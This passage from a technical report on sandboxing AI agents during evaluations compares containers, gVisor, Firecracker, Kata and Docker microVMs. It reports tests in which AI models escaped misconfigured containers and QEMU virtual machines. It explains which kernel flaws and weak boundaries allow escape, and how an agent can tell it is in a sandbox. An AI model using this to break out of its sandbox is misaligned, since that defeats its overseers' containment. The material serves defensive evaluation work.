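Products that package sandboxes add their own delay to fixes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five such products on six measures, including how much of the host each exposes and how quickly its developers release patches. Containers, kernels that run as programs and small virtual machines differed clearly on every architectural measure. But for operators, the most important variable was each product's policy on which version of the underlying software it ships, because a fix doesn't help customers whose product still installs the old version.

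### Misconfiguration may be the commoner cause

A container can also fail outside the kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* cites surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses across the software that runs and manages containers. A wrong setting can also give an agent access to the host, even if the software has no flaw.

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that advanced models could often escape from containers with common misconfigurations (*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*). None solved its hardest scenarios, and every successful escape used a publicly known weakness. In December 2026, the company Escape reported a similar pattern in *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door*, a sponsored article by its own researcher in Help Net Security. In 63 runs with four models, agents escaped from most of the misconfigured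 containers but did not escape from a hardened runc container or a hardened gVisor container.

Attackers outside the laboratory also seem to prefer the easy route. The security company Sysdig observed an AI agent attacking a real system. The agent checked whether it could use Copy Fail, but reached the host through privileged containers that the system's configuration let it create.

These findings are good reasons to check the settings first. If an evaluator replaces runc with a virtual machine but leaves a powerful host connection inside the sandbox, the separate kernel adds little protection. But the findings don't show that a correctly configured container is safe from kernel flaws. Escape gave each attempt a budget of $2, while OpenAI spent about $1,280 for each flaw it found. A $2 attempt mostly tests whether an agent notices an opening that already exists. It gives little information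 about what an agent could do with a longer run, a larger budget or a newly published exploit.

An evaluator can also eliminate configuration errors more reliably than kernel flaws. A team can list its containers' settings, compare them with a safe configuration and correct every error within a day. It can't do the same for kernel flaws that nobody has reported, so the risk from the kernel remains after the team has fixed every problem it knows about.

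### Small chances over many runs

Evaluators and training teams run sandboxes in large numbers, so even a very unlikely failure deserves attention. Suppose the chance that an agent escapes is 1 in 100,000 in each run, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that none of 50,000 runs ends in an escape is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 50,000 times, which is about 0.61. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

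1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent.

| Independent runs | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

To keep the total chance of an escape below 1 percent over 50,000 runs, a team would need an escape rate of about 1 in 5 million per run. No practical test could confirm such a rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below even 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an escape. If all of Escape's 63 runs had been in hardened containers and none had escaped, the true rate could still have been as high as 4.6 percent at the same confidence level.

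The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on identical kernels are not. Any kernel flaw that the model can exploit is present in every run, and if there is no such flaw, this kind of escape cannot happen, however many runs there are.

In a second example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the kernel contains a flaw the model can use, and if it does, the model uses it in 1 run out of 100. The average risk per run is again 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of escapes over 50,000 runs is again 0.5. But the chance of at least one escape is now only about 0.1 percent, because 999 times out of 1,000 the kernel has no such flaw. If the kernel does have the flaw, the team can expect around 500 escapes.

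For the same average risk, the chance that anything goes wrong is therefore lower than 39 percent, but the damage if something does is greater than that estimate implies. A team that could recover from one escape might not recover from hundreds, especially if the agents reached the same storage or credentials.

Shared flaws also make a good record less reassuring. After 50,000 runs without an escape, a team has evidence only about the kernel and models it tested. If someone then publishes a flaw in that kernel, the risk rises for every run that starts before the team installs the fix. If the model uses the flaw to escape in 1 run out of 100, and 1,000 runs start during that time, the chance of at least one escape is 99.996 percent. A stronger model can also raise the risk without any new disclosure, because it may be able to use flaws that earlier models couldn't.

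One escape can also compromise other trials. On a host with 40 sandboxes, an agent that controls the shared kernel also controls the other 39. An altered file in the page cache can affect trials that start later.

Using several kernel versions spreads the risk only if the versions have different flaws. Copy Fail had been in Linux for about nine years, so a team with a mix of older Ubuntu releases would have had it on every host. A team that had already moved to Ubuntu 26.04 would have avoided Copy Fail but would have had to deal with Dirty Frag eight days later, because it affected that release too.

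## gVisor: a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor reduces the danger from flaws in Linux by putting a different kernel between the agent's commands and the host's. Google released it as open-source software in 2018. Operators use it by replacing runc with gVisor's own program, `runsc`.

### The Sentry and the Gofer

gVisor's kernel is a program named the Sentry, and each sandbox has its own. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry has its own versions of Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems, network code and namespaces. It never passes a program's system call through to the host. If the Sentry lacks a feature, the agent can't use it, even if the host's kernel has it.

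The Sentry can handle some calls without the host. When a program requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and an administrator who lists the host's processes won't find the agent's `ls`. Other calls require the host. For example, if one program in the sandbox is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may use a host call to pause one of its own threads. But the agent's program doesn't choose which host calls the Sentry makes.

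A separate program, the Gofer, gives the Sentry access to the container's files. Each container has its own Gofer, which has slightly more access to the host than the Sentry does.

gVisor also has to catch the agent's system calls before the host carries them out. Its default method, Systrap, uses seccomp for this. Docker uses seccomp to decide whether a call may go ahead, whereas Systrap uses it to stop the call so that the Sentry can handle it. Another method, named KVM after a part of Linux, uses the processor's virtualization features. Both methods rely on code in the host's kernel, though on different parts of it.

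The Sentry has few capabilities and runs in its own user namespace with a strict seccomp filter. In the usual configuration, the filter stops it from starting other programs or opening network connections on the host. The agent can still do both inside the sandbox, because the Sentry implements them itself. The Sentry can make roughly 70 host system calls, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026).

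A filter this strict would break many of an agent's tools if it applied to them directly. But it only has to allow what the Sentry needs, which gVisor's developers know.

### Opening one file

Suppose the agent's program opens `/work/notes.txt`, a file stored on the host's disk. The table shows which code handles each step.

| Step | runc | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the call | The host's kernel applies Docker's seccomp filter and continues | The host's kernel stops the call, and the Sentry takes over |
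| Reading the path and options | The host's kernel | The Sentry |
| Checking the program's permissions | The host's kernel | The Sentry |
| Opening the file on disk | The host's kernel, for the agent's program | The host's kernel, for the Gofer |
| Returning the result | The host's kernel gives the program a number for the open file | The Gofer passes the open file to the Sentry, which gives the program a number of its own |

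With runc, the host's kernel interprets everything the program supplies, including the path and the memory address where the path is stored. gVisor's Sentry interprets these first. The host's kernel may still receive something the agent chose, such as a file name, but only in a call that gVisor's code has put together.

After the Gofer passes an open file to the Sentry, the Sentry can usually read and write it without going through the Gofer again. Some files, such as those in `/proc`, exist only inside the Sentry, so opening them involves neither the Gofer nor the host's disk.

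The `directfs` setting, on by default, lets the Sentry open the container's files itself. This is faster, but it also allows the Sentry to make host calls that open files. An operator who prefers the stricter arrangement in the table can turn `directfs` off.

### What an attacker would need

Under gVisor, an agent can't directly reach a flaw in how the host handles a system call unless gVisor makes that call itself. Even then, the agent has to influence the call enough to trigger the flaw. To escape through the host's kernel, an agent would normally have to take over the Sentry through a flaw in gVisor, then exploit a flaw in that kernel using only the system calls the Sentry is allowed to make.

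The kernel flaws of 2026 fit this reasoning. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and a later flaw, Fragnesia, as having no effect on GKE Sandbox, Google's gVisor service. Google has a commercial interest in the service, but the result follows from the design. To use Copy Fail, a program has to create a particular kind of socket on the host. Under gVisor, the request goes to the Sentry, which normally can't create new sockets on the host.

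gVisor doesn't protect against such flaws by giving each sandbox a separate page cache. According to gVisor's *Resource Model*, several sandboxes can share the host's memory for the same file. If an ordinary container on the same host used Copy Fail to alter a cached file, a gVisor sandbox that shared the file could therefore read the altered version. Evaluators who choose gVisor for this reason should avoid mixing it with ordinary containers on one host.

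Requiring two flaws can make an escape much less likely. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to exploit each, and the chances were independent, its chance of being able to exploit both would be 1 in a million. The Sentry and Linux share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. But a model skilled enough to exploit one is more likely to be able to exploit the other, so the real chance would be higher than 1 in a million.

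gVisor has had flaws of its own. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* lists one in `runsc`, rated 7.8 out of 10, that let unprivileged users reach restricted files. The developers wrote gVisor in Go because the language prevents many memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Go doesn't prevent errors of logic, however, and Google classifies Copy Fail as one of those.

Some attacks don't involve the Sentry. In June 2026, Google reported flaws in containerd, which prepares a container before gVisor starts. gVisor doesn't protect the host from some of these, according to Google Cloud's *GKE* security feed. The attacks require permission to create containers, so they matter most if a trial lets the agent create containers or supply its own images. By contrast, Google Cloud says that three runc flaws from November 2025, which allowed full escapes, didn't affect its gVisor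 service.

gVisor also doesn't stop programs from inferring secrets through the processor's timing and caches, and it relies on the host's control groups to limit resource use.

### How it differs from a filter and from a virtual machine

The host kernel still handles every system call that a seccomp filter allows. Google's default filter blocked one of the two routes for exploiting the Dirty Frag flaw, because that route needed a new user namespace, but it didn't block the Copy Fail flaw. gVisor kept programs from reaching either flaw without a rule written for either one.

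A virtual machine also has a second kernel, usually a full copy of Linux running on simulated hardware. When a program in it reads a file, that kernel requests data from a simulated disk, and the software that simulates the disk requests the data from the host. gVisor doesn't simulate hardware. The Sentry translates the program's request directly into requests for files, memory and threads on the host.

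A gVisor sandbox can take memory from the host as it needs it and return it later, like an ordinary process, whereas a virtual machine typically reserves memory when it starts. The drawback is lower compatibility, because gVisor's developers have to reimplement each Linux feature that a virtual machine gets by running Linux itself.

### METR's comparison of what a process sees

METR compared what a process sees in an ordinary container and under gVisor. The table combines its main observations.

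| What the process checks | runc | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers its calls | The host's kernel | `4.19.0-gvisor` |
| List of addresses in the kernel's code | Filled in | Empty |
| Kernel debugging directory | Present | Absent |
| Creating a user namespace | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Writing to `/proc/sysrq-trigger` | Blocked | Allowed |

The last two rows don't show that gVisor is less secure, because `/proc/sysrq-trigger` and the user namespace both exist only inside the Sentry. Root can restart an ordinary Linux machine by writing to that file, but under gVisor the write never affects the host. Creating a user namespace under gVisor also gives the agent no new power over the host's kernel.

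A process under gVisor also finds no seccomp filter on itself, because the filter that protects the host applies to the Sentry, where the process can't see it. A script that checks a sandbox from inside could therefore report three serious weaknesses that don't exist. METR advises evaluators who score escape attempts to judge whether the agent reached the host, not whether it could see a dangerous-looking interface.

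These imitations are also useful for ordinary tasks. METR's Nitro virtual machines don't provide user namespaces, so METR recommends gVisor for tasks that need Chromium's internal sandbox.

An agent can easily tell that it is in a gVisor sandbox, because the kernel's version includes the name. The kernel log also contains invented messages, such as "Committing treasure map to memory..." This could matter in an evaluation that is meant to look like a real server.

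### Programs that fail

The largest published compatibility test comes from the technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes 74,379 comparisons, each between runs of the same coding test case under runc and gVisor. The researchers used AI agents to find out why results differed, then fixed many of the causes.

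| Set of test cases | Number | Passed under runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing runc with gVisor now causes almost no loss of correctness. That is fair for these test cases, but the engineers measured the improvement on the same cases they had used to find the problems. For programs that nobody has tried under gVisor, the earlier gap of 1.6 percentage points may be a better estimate of the loss.

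Results also varied between sets, which the overall average doesn't show. Two Terminal-Bench tasks that worked under runc still failed under gVisor after the fixes. On Multi-SWE-bench, gVisor scored 3 points higher than runc, probably because of unreliable tests or differences in the environment, since gVisor is only meant to behave like Linux.

Failures were concentrated in a few projects, and one fix could repair hundreds of cases. Programs that had trouble included:

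- Syncthing, which synchronizes files. Its tests used a system call for copying data that gVisor lacked.
- `tmux`, which keeps terminal sessions open. An error in gVisor made it use 96.6 percent of a processor core while idle, compared with almost nothing under runc. On a host with 40 such sandboxes, that would waste about 39 cores.
- Interactive terminal programs, some of which received the wrong signals.
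- Diagnostic tools that read files in `/proc` or `/sys` that gVisor didn't provide.

The engineers fixed the first two problems and many of the others. gVisor's developers have also added larger features, including support for systemd and full desktop applications, which they announced in September 2026.

Some programs fail more often under gVisor even though gVisor behaves correctly. Slower system calls change the timing of parallel work, which can expose errors in the program. One Android build often failed under gVisor because one part tried to delete a directory while another was still writing to it. The same build also failed in five of seven runs under runc, so Tan and colleagues recommend repeating a failed test under runc before blaming gVisor.

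### Programs that slow down

gVisor doesn't slow down calculations, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. The delay comes when the program makes a system call. For a 2021 report published by gVisor, engineers at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, timed the call that returns a process's number. Linux took 62 nanoseconds, or 236 with an added defence against a processor flaw, while gVisor with the KVM method took 830.

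Each call took 768 nanoseconds longer than in the fastest Linux measurement. That would slow a program that makes 10,000 such calls per second by less than 1 percent. If a program made a million, a second of work would take almost 1.8 seconds. These figures come from an old processor, and Systrap's overhead is different, but they show why the slowdown depends so much on how often a program makes these calls.

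gVisor's *Performance Guide* names Redis, web services that do little work per request, and servers of small files as difficult cases. Most of its measurements use an older, much slower way of catching calls, so they aren't a good guide to current speeds.

Software builds, which agents often run, fall between these extremes. When gVisor (2024) measured a build of Abseil, a collection of C++ code, the Sentry's own seccomp filter took up to 3.4 seconds, about 3.6 percent of the total time and 15 percent of gVisor's overhead. The build therefore took roughly 94 seconds, about 23 of them because of gVisor, or about a third longer than without a sandbox.

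File access used to be a serious weakness of gVisor. In *Performance of gvisor* (2018), a discussion among users and developers, Al Izi reported that disk operations were almost ten times slower than normal. Fabricio Voznika replied that programs opening many files would suffer most, because each request had to go through the Gofer. Developers have since rewritten much of this code. According to Google Cloud, a new protocol between the Sentry and the Gofer cut start-up times on one of its services by more than 25 percent in 2022.

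Current disk measurements of gVisor may be misleading. In August 2026, a user reported in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* that gVisor was five to six times faster than runc on one disk test. gVisor has no obvious way to make a disk faster, so the two systems were probably not doing the same work. A team can get a more useful figure by timing its own tasks under both gVisor and runc.

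gVisor can also save time between trials by saving a running sandbox and restoring it later. In November 2026, its developers reported restoring a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory in 939 milliseconds from a slow disk, down from 5,106. It took 71 milliseconds when the saved files were already in the host's memory. A team could install a task's software once and start every attempt from the saved state.

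### The host's kernel is still underneath

gVisor's Sentry is still a process on the host's kernel. The host schedules its threads, manages its memory and enforces its seccomp filter. If an agent takes over the Sentry, one flaw in the roughly 70 system calls available to it could be enough to give the agent control of the host. shayon.dev ranks small virtual machines above gVisor because the processor enforces their boundary.

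gVisor's developers answer that virtual machines rely on the host too. In their gVisor security model, they argue that the host code behind a simulated device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the supporting program often runs without a sandbox of its own. They also note that gVisor can use the same virtualization features, so those features alone don't decide which system is safer. Elsewhere, though, they call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation" and mainly object to their cost.

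Their answer shows that a badly built virtual machine can expose more of the host than gVisor does, but not that gVisor is as strong as a virtual machine with few devices and a well-confined supporting program.

Operators can also run gVisor inside an ordinary cloud virtual machine, because Systrap works there. An agent that got through both the Sentry and the kernel below it would control that virtual machine, but would still need a way through the hypervisor. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it could run this way, whereas small virtual machines would have required physical servers.

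Operators can fix a flaw in the Sentry without restarting the host by installing a new version of `runsc`. The fix protects every sandbox they start afterwards. They still have to update the host's kernel to fix flaws in the host system calls the Sentry uses.

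## Virtual machines: a separate kernel behind hardware isolation

A virtual machine runs a real kernel, rather than imitating Linux as gVisor does, and relies on the processor to isolate that kernel from the host. Everything that runs inside the machine, including its kernel, is usually called the "guest."

On a Linux host, the hypervisor consists of KVM, which is part of the host's kernel and controls the processor's virtualization features, and a virtual machine monitor, which is an ordinary program on the host. According to Wilhelm (2021), the monitor uses KVM to create virtual machines, gives them processors and memory, and intercepts their attempts to use devices. QEMU has long been the standard monitor for KVM, and Firecracker is a much smaller one.

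### Guest mode and host mode

Processors have long had a privileged level for the kernel and an unprivileged level for programs. Virtualization adds a separate distinction between host mode and guest mode. A guest kernel runs at the privileged level, but in guest mode, where the processor hands certain operations to the host instead of carrying them out. A virtual processor runs as follows:

1. The monitor asks KVM to run the virtual processor. On the host, this is just one of the monitor's threads, which the host's kernel schedules like any other.
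2. KVM saves the host's processor state, loads the guest's and switches to guest mode.
3. The processor runs the guest's instructions directly. When a program in the guest makes a system call, the processor jumps to the guest kernel, and neither KVM nor the monitor takes part.
4. When the guest attempts something reserved for the host, the processor switches back to host mode and continues in KVM, at an address the guest can't change. This switch is an "exit".
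5. KVM handles the cause of the exit or passes it to the monitor, and then the guest continues.

Exits happen when the guest uses a simulated device, runs certain privileged instructions or accesses memory that the host hasn't supplied yet. The host's timer also causes them, so a guest in an endless loop can't occupy a processor indefinitely.

Memory needs its own protection, because a kernel normally controls all of it. Programs use virtual addresses, and a kernel keeps tables that translate these into positions in physical memory. In a virtual machine, the processor translates twice:

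program's address → guest's "physical" address → host's physical address.

The guest kernel controls the first translation and KVM controls the second. Suppose the guest kernel's table maps a program's page 5 to the guest's page 900, and KVM's table maps page 900 to page 71,200 of real memory. A hostile guest kernel can change its own table to map page 5 to any number, but the processor then looks that number up in KVM's table. It finds either memory that belongs to the same virtual machine or no entry, and a missing entry causes an exit. No entry in KVM's table maps to the table itself, so the guest can't edit it.

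A kernel flaw does less damage in a virtual machine. An attacker who can write anywhere in the guest kernel's memory can become root in the guest and remove every container restriction there, but still can't address the host's memory.

Translating twice takes time. With tables of four levels, an ordinary lookup needs up to 4 memory reads. In a virtual machine, each of the guest's four table entries has an address that needs 4 reads to translate and 1 to fetch, and the final address needs another 4:

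4 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 24 reads.

Processors keep recent translations in a cache, so most memory accesses avoid this delay. It slows programs most when they read and write scattered addresses across a large amount of memory.

### One disk write

Suppose an agent's program in a Firecracker virtual machine adds a line to `/work/notes.txt`.

1. The program makes a system call. The guest kernel checks the program's permissions and copies the line into its own page cache. The host hasn't taken part yet.
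2. Later, the guest kernel decides where on its disk the data belongs, for example at block 2,048. Its disk driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory, which Firecracker can also read. The request gives the block number, the length and the location of the data.
3. The driver announces the request by writing to a special address. No memory lies behind that address, so the processor exits to KVM, which alerts Firecracker.
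4. Firecracker checks the request. The guest's disk is typically one large file on the host, and with blocks of 512 bytes, block 2,048 starts 1,048,576 bytes into that file. Firecracker makes a host system call to write the data there.
5. When the write is complete, Firecracker marks the request as finished, and the guest kernel receives an interrupt, the signal that a real disk would send.

The host receives a disk position and some bytes, but no file name, owner or permissions. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that they chose this design for security. File systems are large and complex, so offering the guest only disk blocks prevents it from accessing a substantial part of the host's kernel.

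A hostile guest kernel can still put any data in the queue, such as a false length or an address that doesn't exist. The boundary therefore depends on how thoroughly the monitor checks each request and on the host code that handles the data afterwards.

### Firecracker: few devices and a confined monitor

Amazon Web Services released Firecracker as open-source software in late 2018. The company had built Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs, on traditional virtual machines. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), those machines couldn't provide the faster scaling that customers wanted.

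Agache and colleagues kept KVM but replaced QEMU, and most of the security argument rests on what they left out.

| | QEMU | Firecracker (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Simulated devices | More than 40, including USB, video and audio | Network, disk, serial port and part of a keyboard controller |
| Host system calls | Up to 270 | 24, plus 30 kinds of device request |

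Firecracker's developers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Later versions add a few devices, including a source of random numbers and a way for the host to reclaim memory, but the total is still small. KVM adds another 120,000 lines of code, whichever virtual machine monitor the operator chooses.

The 2020 paper gives a start time of less than 125 milliseconds, from the request to the first application code running, and a memory overhead of less than 5 MB per virtual machine. One host could create up to 150 virtual machines per second. For 40 sandboxes, the overhead is less than 200 MB, not counting the memory each guest uses for its own kernel and cached files, which virtual machines can't share as containers do.

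Firecracker also limits how many operations and bytes per second each simulated disk and network card can handle. Agache and colleagues put these limits in the device code because they didn't trust a guest to limit itself, and because every request uses the host's processor time as well as the guest's.

A launcher called the jailer confines Firecracker before the guest starts, in case the guest takes Firecracker over. The jailer uses the same mechanisms as a container. Firecracker gets its own process numbers and network, a nearly empty directory tree, reduced privileges and a seccomp filter, and the jailer can also place it in control groups. Like the filter on gVisor's Sentry, Firecracker's filter only has to suit a known program. It allows 24 system calls, while the Sentry's allows roughly 70.

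Even so, Firecracker relies on the host's Linux kernel to schedule processors, manage memory, store data and carry network traffic. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the trusted computing base. They defend the design by citing research that found that only 3 percent of kernel flaws were in frequently used code, which in their experience is largely the code a monitor needs. That research predates the AI-driven searches for flaws in 2026, and a serious flaw has since been found in the host's network code.

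### Kata Containers and Nitro

Kata Containers lets users run a virtual machine in place of an ordinary container. Its runtime starts a small virtual machine, and a program inside that machine then starts the container. Kata works with several monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker, so an evaluator can't tell how much host code an agent can reach just from knowing that a sandbox uses Kata. METR's version uses Cloud Hypervisor, which shares much of its code with Firecracker, and adds a signed guest kernel and a network proxy outside the virtual machine.

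In METR's Kata sandboxes, the two restricted network settings make each program wait at its start until the system has recorded it. This wait, not virtualization, is the main reason some programs run slowly there. With half a processor core, a shell loop that started programs one after another managed about 35 per second on these settings, compared with 410 on the open setting. At those rates, a build that started 10,000 small programs in sequence would take almost five minutes instead of 24 seconds. The difference disappeared when 64 loops ran at once.

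METR's Kata setup also stops a virtual machine after about 8 GiB of recorded traffic, which includes command output and copied files. The first sandbox from a large image can take several minutes to start on a new machine, because the image must be copied to the virtual machine's disk. A boot time of 125 milliseconds is therefore a poor predictor of the delay before a trial starts. Vercel's *MicroVMs vs. containers for running AI-generated code* recommends measuring the time from submitting a job to receiving a usable result.

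Amazon's current cloud servers use the Nitro hypervisor. Amazon moved much of the work of simulating disks and network cards to separate hardware, which leaves less software on the host for a guest to attack. Amazon maintains the hypervisor, so an evaluator doesn't have to patch it but can't inspect it.

METR's platform, Hawk, can run each container of a task in its own Nitro virtual machine. If Hawk selected Nitro by default and the sandbox is unsuitable, for example because it uses a shared storage volume, Hawk runs the sandbox under gVisor and logs the reason. Samples in the same evaluation can therefore have different isolation boundaries. An evaluator can prevent this by naming Nitro in the configuration, and Hawk then rejects a sandbox with a shared volume instead of running it under gVisor.

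### What still has to work

A virtual machine guarantees that taking over the guest's kernel does not by itself give an attacker control of the host. Vercel (2026), which hosts web applications and sells sandboxes for agents, designs for this case by assuming that customers' code has root in its container, full control of the guest kernel and a motive to reach the host.

The guarantee depends on four components around the guest.

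| Component | What it has to do correctly |
|---|---|
| Processor | Enforce guest mode and both memory translations, and keep secrets from leaking between modes |
| KVM | Fill in its translation table and handle every exit |
| Monitor | Check every request to a simulated device |
| Host's network and storage code | Handle whatever data the monitor passes on |

The jailer adds protection only against a failure of the monitor. An attacker who takes over KVM controls the host's kernel, which enforces the jailer's restrictions.

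Processors can leak information even when every program on the host is correct. To save time, they predict which instructions will come next and start them early, and wrong predictions leave traces that other code can measure. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that exploits this mechanism. Code in a guest could influence the predictions the processor made for the monitor, and so read secrets from the monitor's memory. The attack worked against QEMU on several generations of AMD processors and on some older Intel ones. Linux now clears the relevant predictions before the monitor runs, which slightly reduces speed.

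VMScape leaks data but doesn't give a guest control of the host. An evaluator can therefore limit the harm by keeping API keys and hidden answers off machines that run sandboxes. Agache and colleagues also recommend turning off the feature that runs two threads on one processor core, and not letting virtual machines share files or identical pages of memory. They warn that no single layer can stop all such leaks. These leaks are no reason to prefer containers, which run on the same processors and need similar precautions.

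### One virtual machine per trial, or one for many

A virtual machine separates trials only if each trial has its own. Vercel notes that moving containers to a cloud server doesn't give each container a separate kernel, even though the server is usually a virtual machine. The server's hypervisor protects the cloud provider and its other customers from the evaluator's agents, but doesn't separate those agents from one another.

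For 40 trials on one physical machine, the arrangement decides how far an agent gets with a flaw in the kernel that serves it.

| Arrangement | What the agent can control |
|---|---|
| 40 containers directly on the machine | All 40 trials and the physical machine |
| 40 containers in one virtual machine | All 40 trials |
| 4 virtual machines with 10 containers each | 10 trials |
| 40 virtual machines | Its own trial |

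Sharing a kernel can make sense when all the programs on it belong to one customer. Amazon's Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and separated that customer's programs with containers, so an escape from a container reached only the same customer's work. Amazon later gave each program its own microVM, partly because containers meant trading off security against compatibility, and partly because it was hard to pack work efficiently into virtual machines of fixed size.

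A team needs the results of an evaluation's trials to be independent, which is a reason to give each trial its own virtual machine, even though the trials could be treated as one customer's programs. Containers that have to cooperate, such as an agent's workspace and a test database, can reasonably share a virtual machine. Hidden answers and scoring programs belong in a separate one.

Reuse raises the same problem over time. Lambda keeps a microVM for up to 12 hours and sends it many requests for the same program. If an evaluator did this with trials, an earlier agent could leave altered files or a modified kernel for a later one. A new virtual machine for each trial avoids this, and a pool of machines that have already booted can hide the delay. The average pool size is the creation rate multiplied by the time each creation takes. At 125 milliseconds, a team that starts 8 trials per second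 needs

8 × 0.125 = 1 spare machine.

If preparing each machine takes 30 seconds, the same team needs 240.

MicroVMs are harder to run on rented servers than containers. A server that is already a virtual machine has to pass the processor's virtualization features on to its guests, which not every cloud service allows. Lambda and Vercel run Firecracker directly on physical servers. An agent that escapes from a microVM there reaches a host that serves many other sandboxes.

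### Docker Desktop and Docker Sandboxes

Docker sells two products that place the virtual machine boundary differently. One of them, Docker Desktop, runs all of a user's Linux containers in one virtual machine. The containers share a kernel, so an agent that escapes from one can reach the others and any of the user's folders that Docker Desktop shares with the virtual machine. The agent still has to get past the hypervisor to control the rest of the laptop.

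Docker Sandboxes, a newer product for coding agents, starts a microVM for each sandbox. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent runs inside it with a separate Docker Engine. The agent can therefore build and start containers without access to the host's Docker daemon. In an ordinary container, the agent would need either privileged mode or a connection to that daemon to do this, and both can give it control of the host.

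The agent in Docker Sandboxes runs as an ordinary user but can become root through `sudo`. Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain the agent, not on permissions inside the microVM. However, local tool servers that a user connects through Docker's gateway run on the host, outside the microVM, and so do any containers they start.

Docker built its own monitor for this product instead of using Firecracker, so Firecracker's figures for start time and memory don't apply to it. According to a summary on daily.dev, the monitor works with the operating system's built-in hypervisor, which is Apple's on macOS, Microsoft's on Windows and KVM on Linux. A Docker sandbox's trusted computing base therefore depends on the user's operating system, even when the product and its settings are the same.

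### What two tests in 2026 found

In August 2026, Trail of Bits reported that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber had escaped from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine but had managed only to crash the host against Firecracker. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* reports that Vercel's challenge, which offered up to $1 million for breaking out of its Firecracker sandboxes, ended with one finding rated Critical.

Trail of Bits counts three escapes from QEMU, although the first only crashed the host. The second used flaws that developers had already fixed, but the researcher's version of Linux lacked the fixes. For the third, the researcher rebuilt QEMU and its network library from the newest source code, and the model found several flaws that nobody had reported. The host still ran the older distribution's kernel, and one flaw used in the third attack had already been fixed elsewhere. The researcher had also turned off the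 kernel's protections against processor leaks. The model tried to use such leaks but found them too unreliable.

The test is strong evidence against relying on a general-purpose virtual machine to contain a model with advanced cyber skills, especially on a distribution that receives fixes slowly. The evidence about Firecracker is weaker, because only one model failed to escape in one test, and Trail of Bits thinks it might have succeeded with more time. The crash is itself a bad result, since it would end every other trial on the host. An up-to-date kernel would have prevented the crash, because developers had already fixed the flaws behind it.

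Vercel's challenge tested a live service that its operator had hardened. It ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026, with rewards of up to $50,000 per report. Breaking out of the container into the guest kernel earned no reward, because Vercel doesn't treat the container as a security boundary.

Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the critical flaw, PwnEscape, within three days. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that it let code in a guest read the host's memory in Vercel's live service. Yibelo also used it to crash the host and to gain full control of it on his own machines, set up to match Vercel's. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while people directed the investigation and checked its findings. According to Vercel, none of the reports it received demonstrated access to customers' files, secrets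 or application data.

The flaw was in the host kernel's network code, not in Firecracker or KVM. The monitor's small size gave no protection, because the monitor passed the guest's network traffic to that code as intended. No fix existed before the discovery, so patching couldn't have helped. A microVM can therefore fail even when it is minimal and patched, and this one failed within days of serious effort.

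It is still encouraging that the challenge produced only one critical finding, but this can't be turned into a probability of escape because it isn't known how many skilled researchers took part or how long they worked. The challenge also didn't find every weakness in the product. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a flaw in the product's network filter that could let an agent send data to forbidden destinations without leaving the microVM.

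Both tests suggest that the host's kernel is the main remaining weakness. Choosing Firecracker removes most of QEMU's device code, and installing updates promptly removes flaws that developers have already fixed. Unknown flaws can remain in KVM, where Trail of Bits' model found one, and in the kernel code behind the few remaining devices. This code is still much smaller than what an ordinary container can reach.

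An operator can reduce it further by leaving out devices that a trial doesn't need. METR's most restricted Kata setting gives the virtual machine no network card and sends permitted web traffic through a separate channel to a proxy. This prevents the guest from sending its own network packets through a simulated card, as the PwnEscape attack did. The channel and the proxy then need to be secure.

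## GPUs inside a sandbox

Most sandboxes don't need a GPU, the type of processor that runs large AI models, because the harness calls the model on another machine and the model's commands run on the CPU. A sandbox needs a GPU only if the evaluator runs the model itself inside the sandbox, or if the task is to train, speed up or serve a model. These runs are a special case because the sandboxed code has to send requests to the GPU's driver, which is large and normally runs in the host's kernel.

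Running the model inside the sandbox also puts its weights there. The model's commands might then be able to copy or alter the weights without escaping the sandbox.

### How a container gets a GPU

NVIDIA's GPU driver, the software that operates the GPU, has a part that runs in the kernel and a set of libraries that programs load. The kernel part allocates GPU memory, switches between programs, submits their work and stops programs from accessing each other's GPU memory (Lin, Yan et al., *GPUBreach*, 2026).

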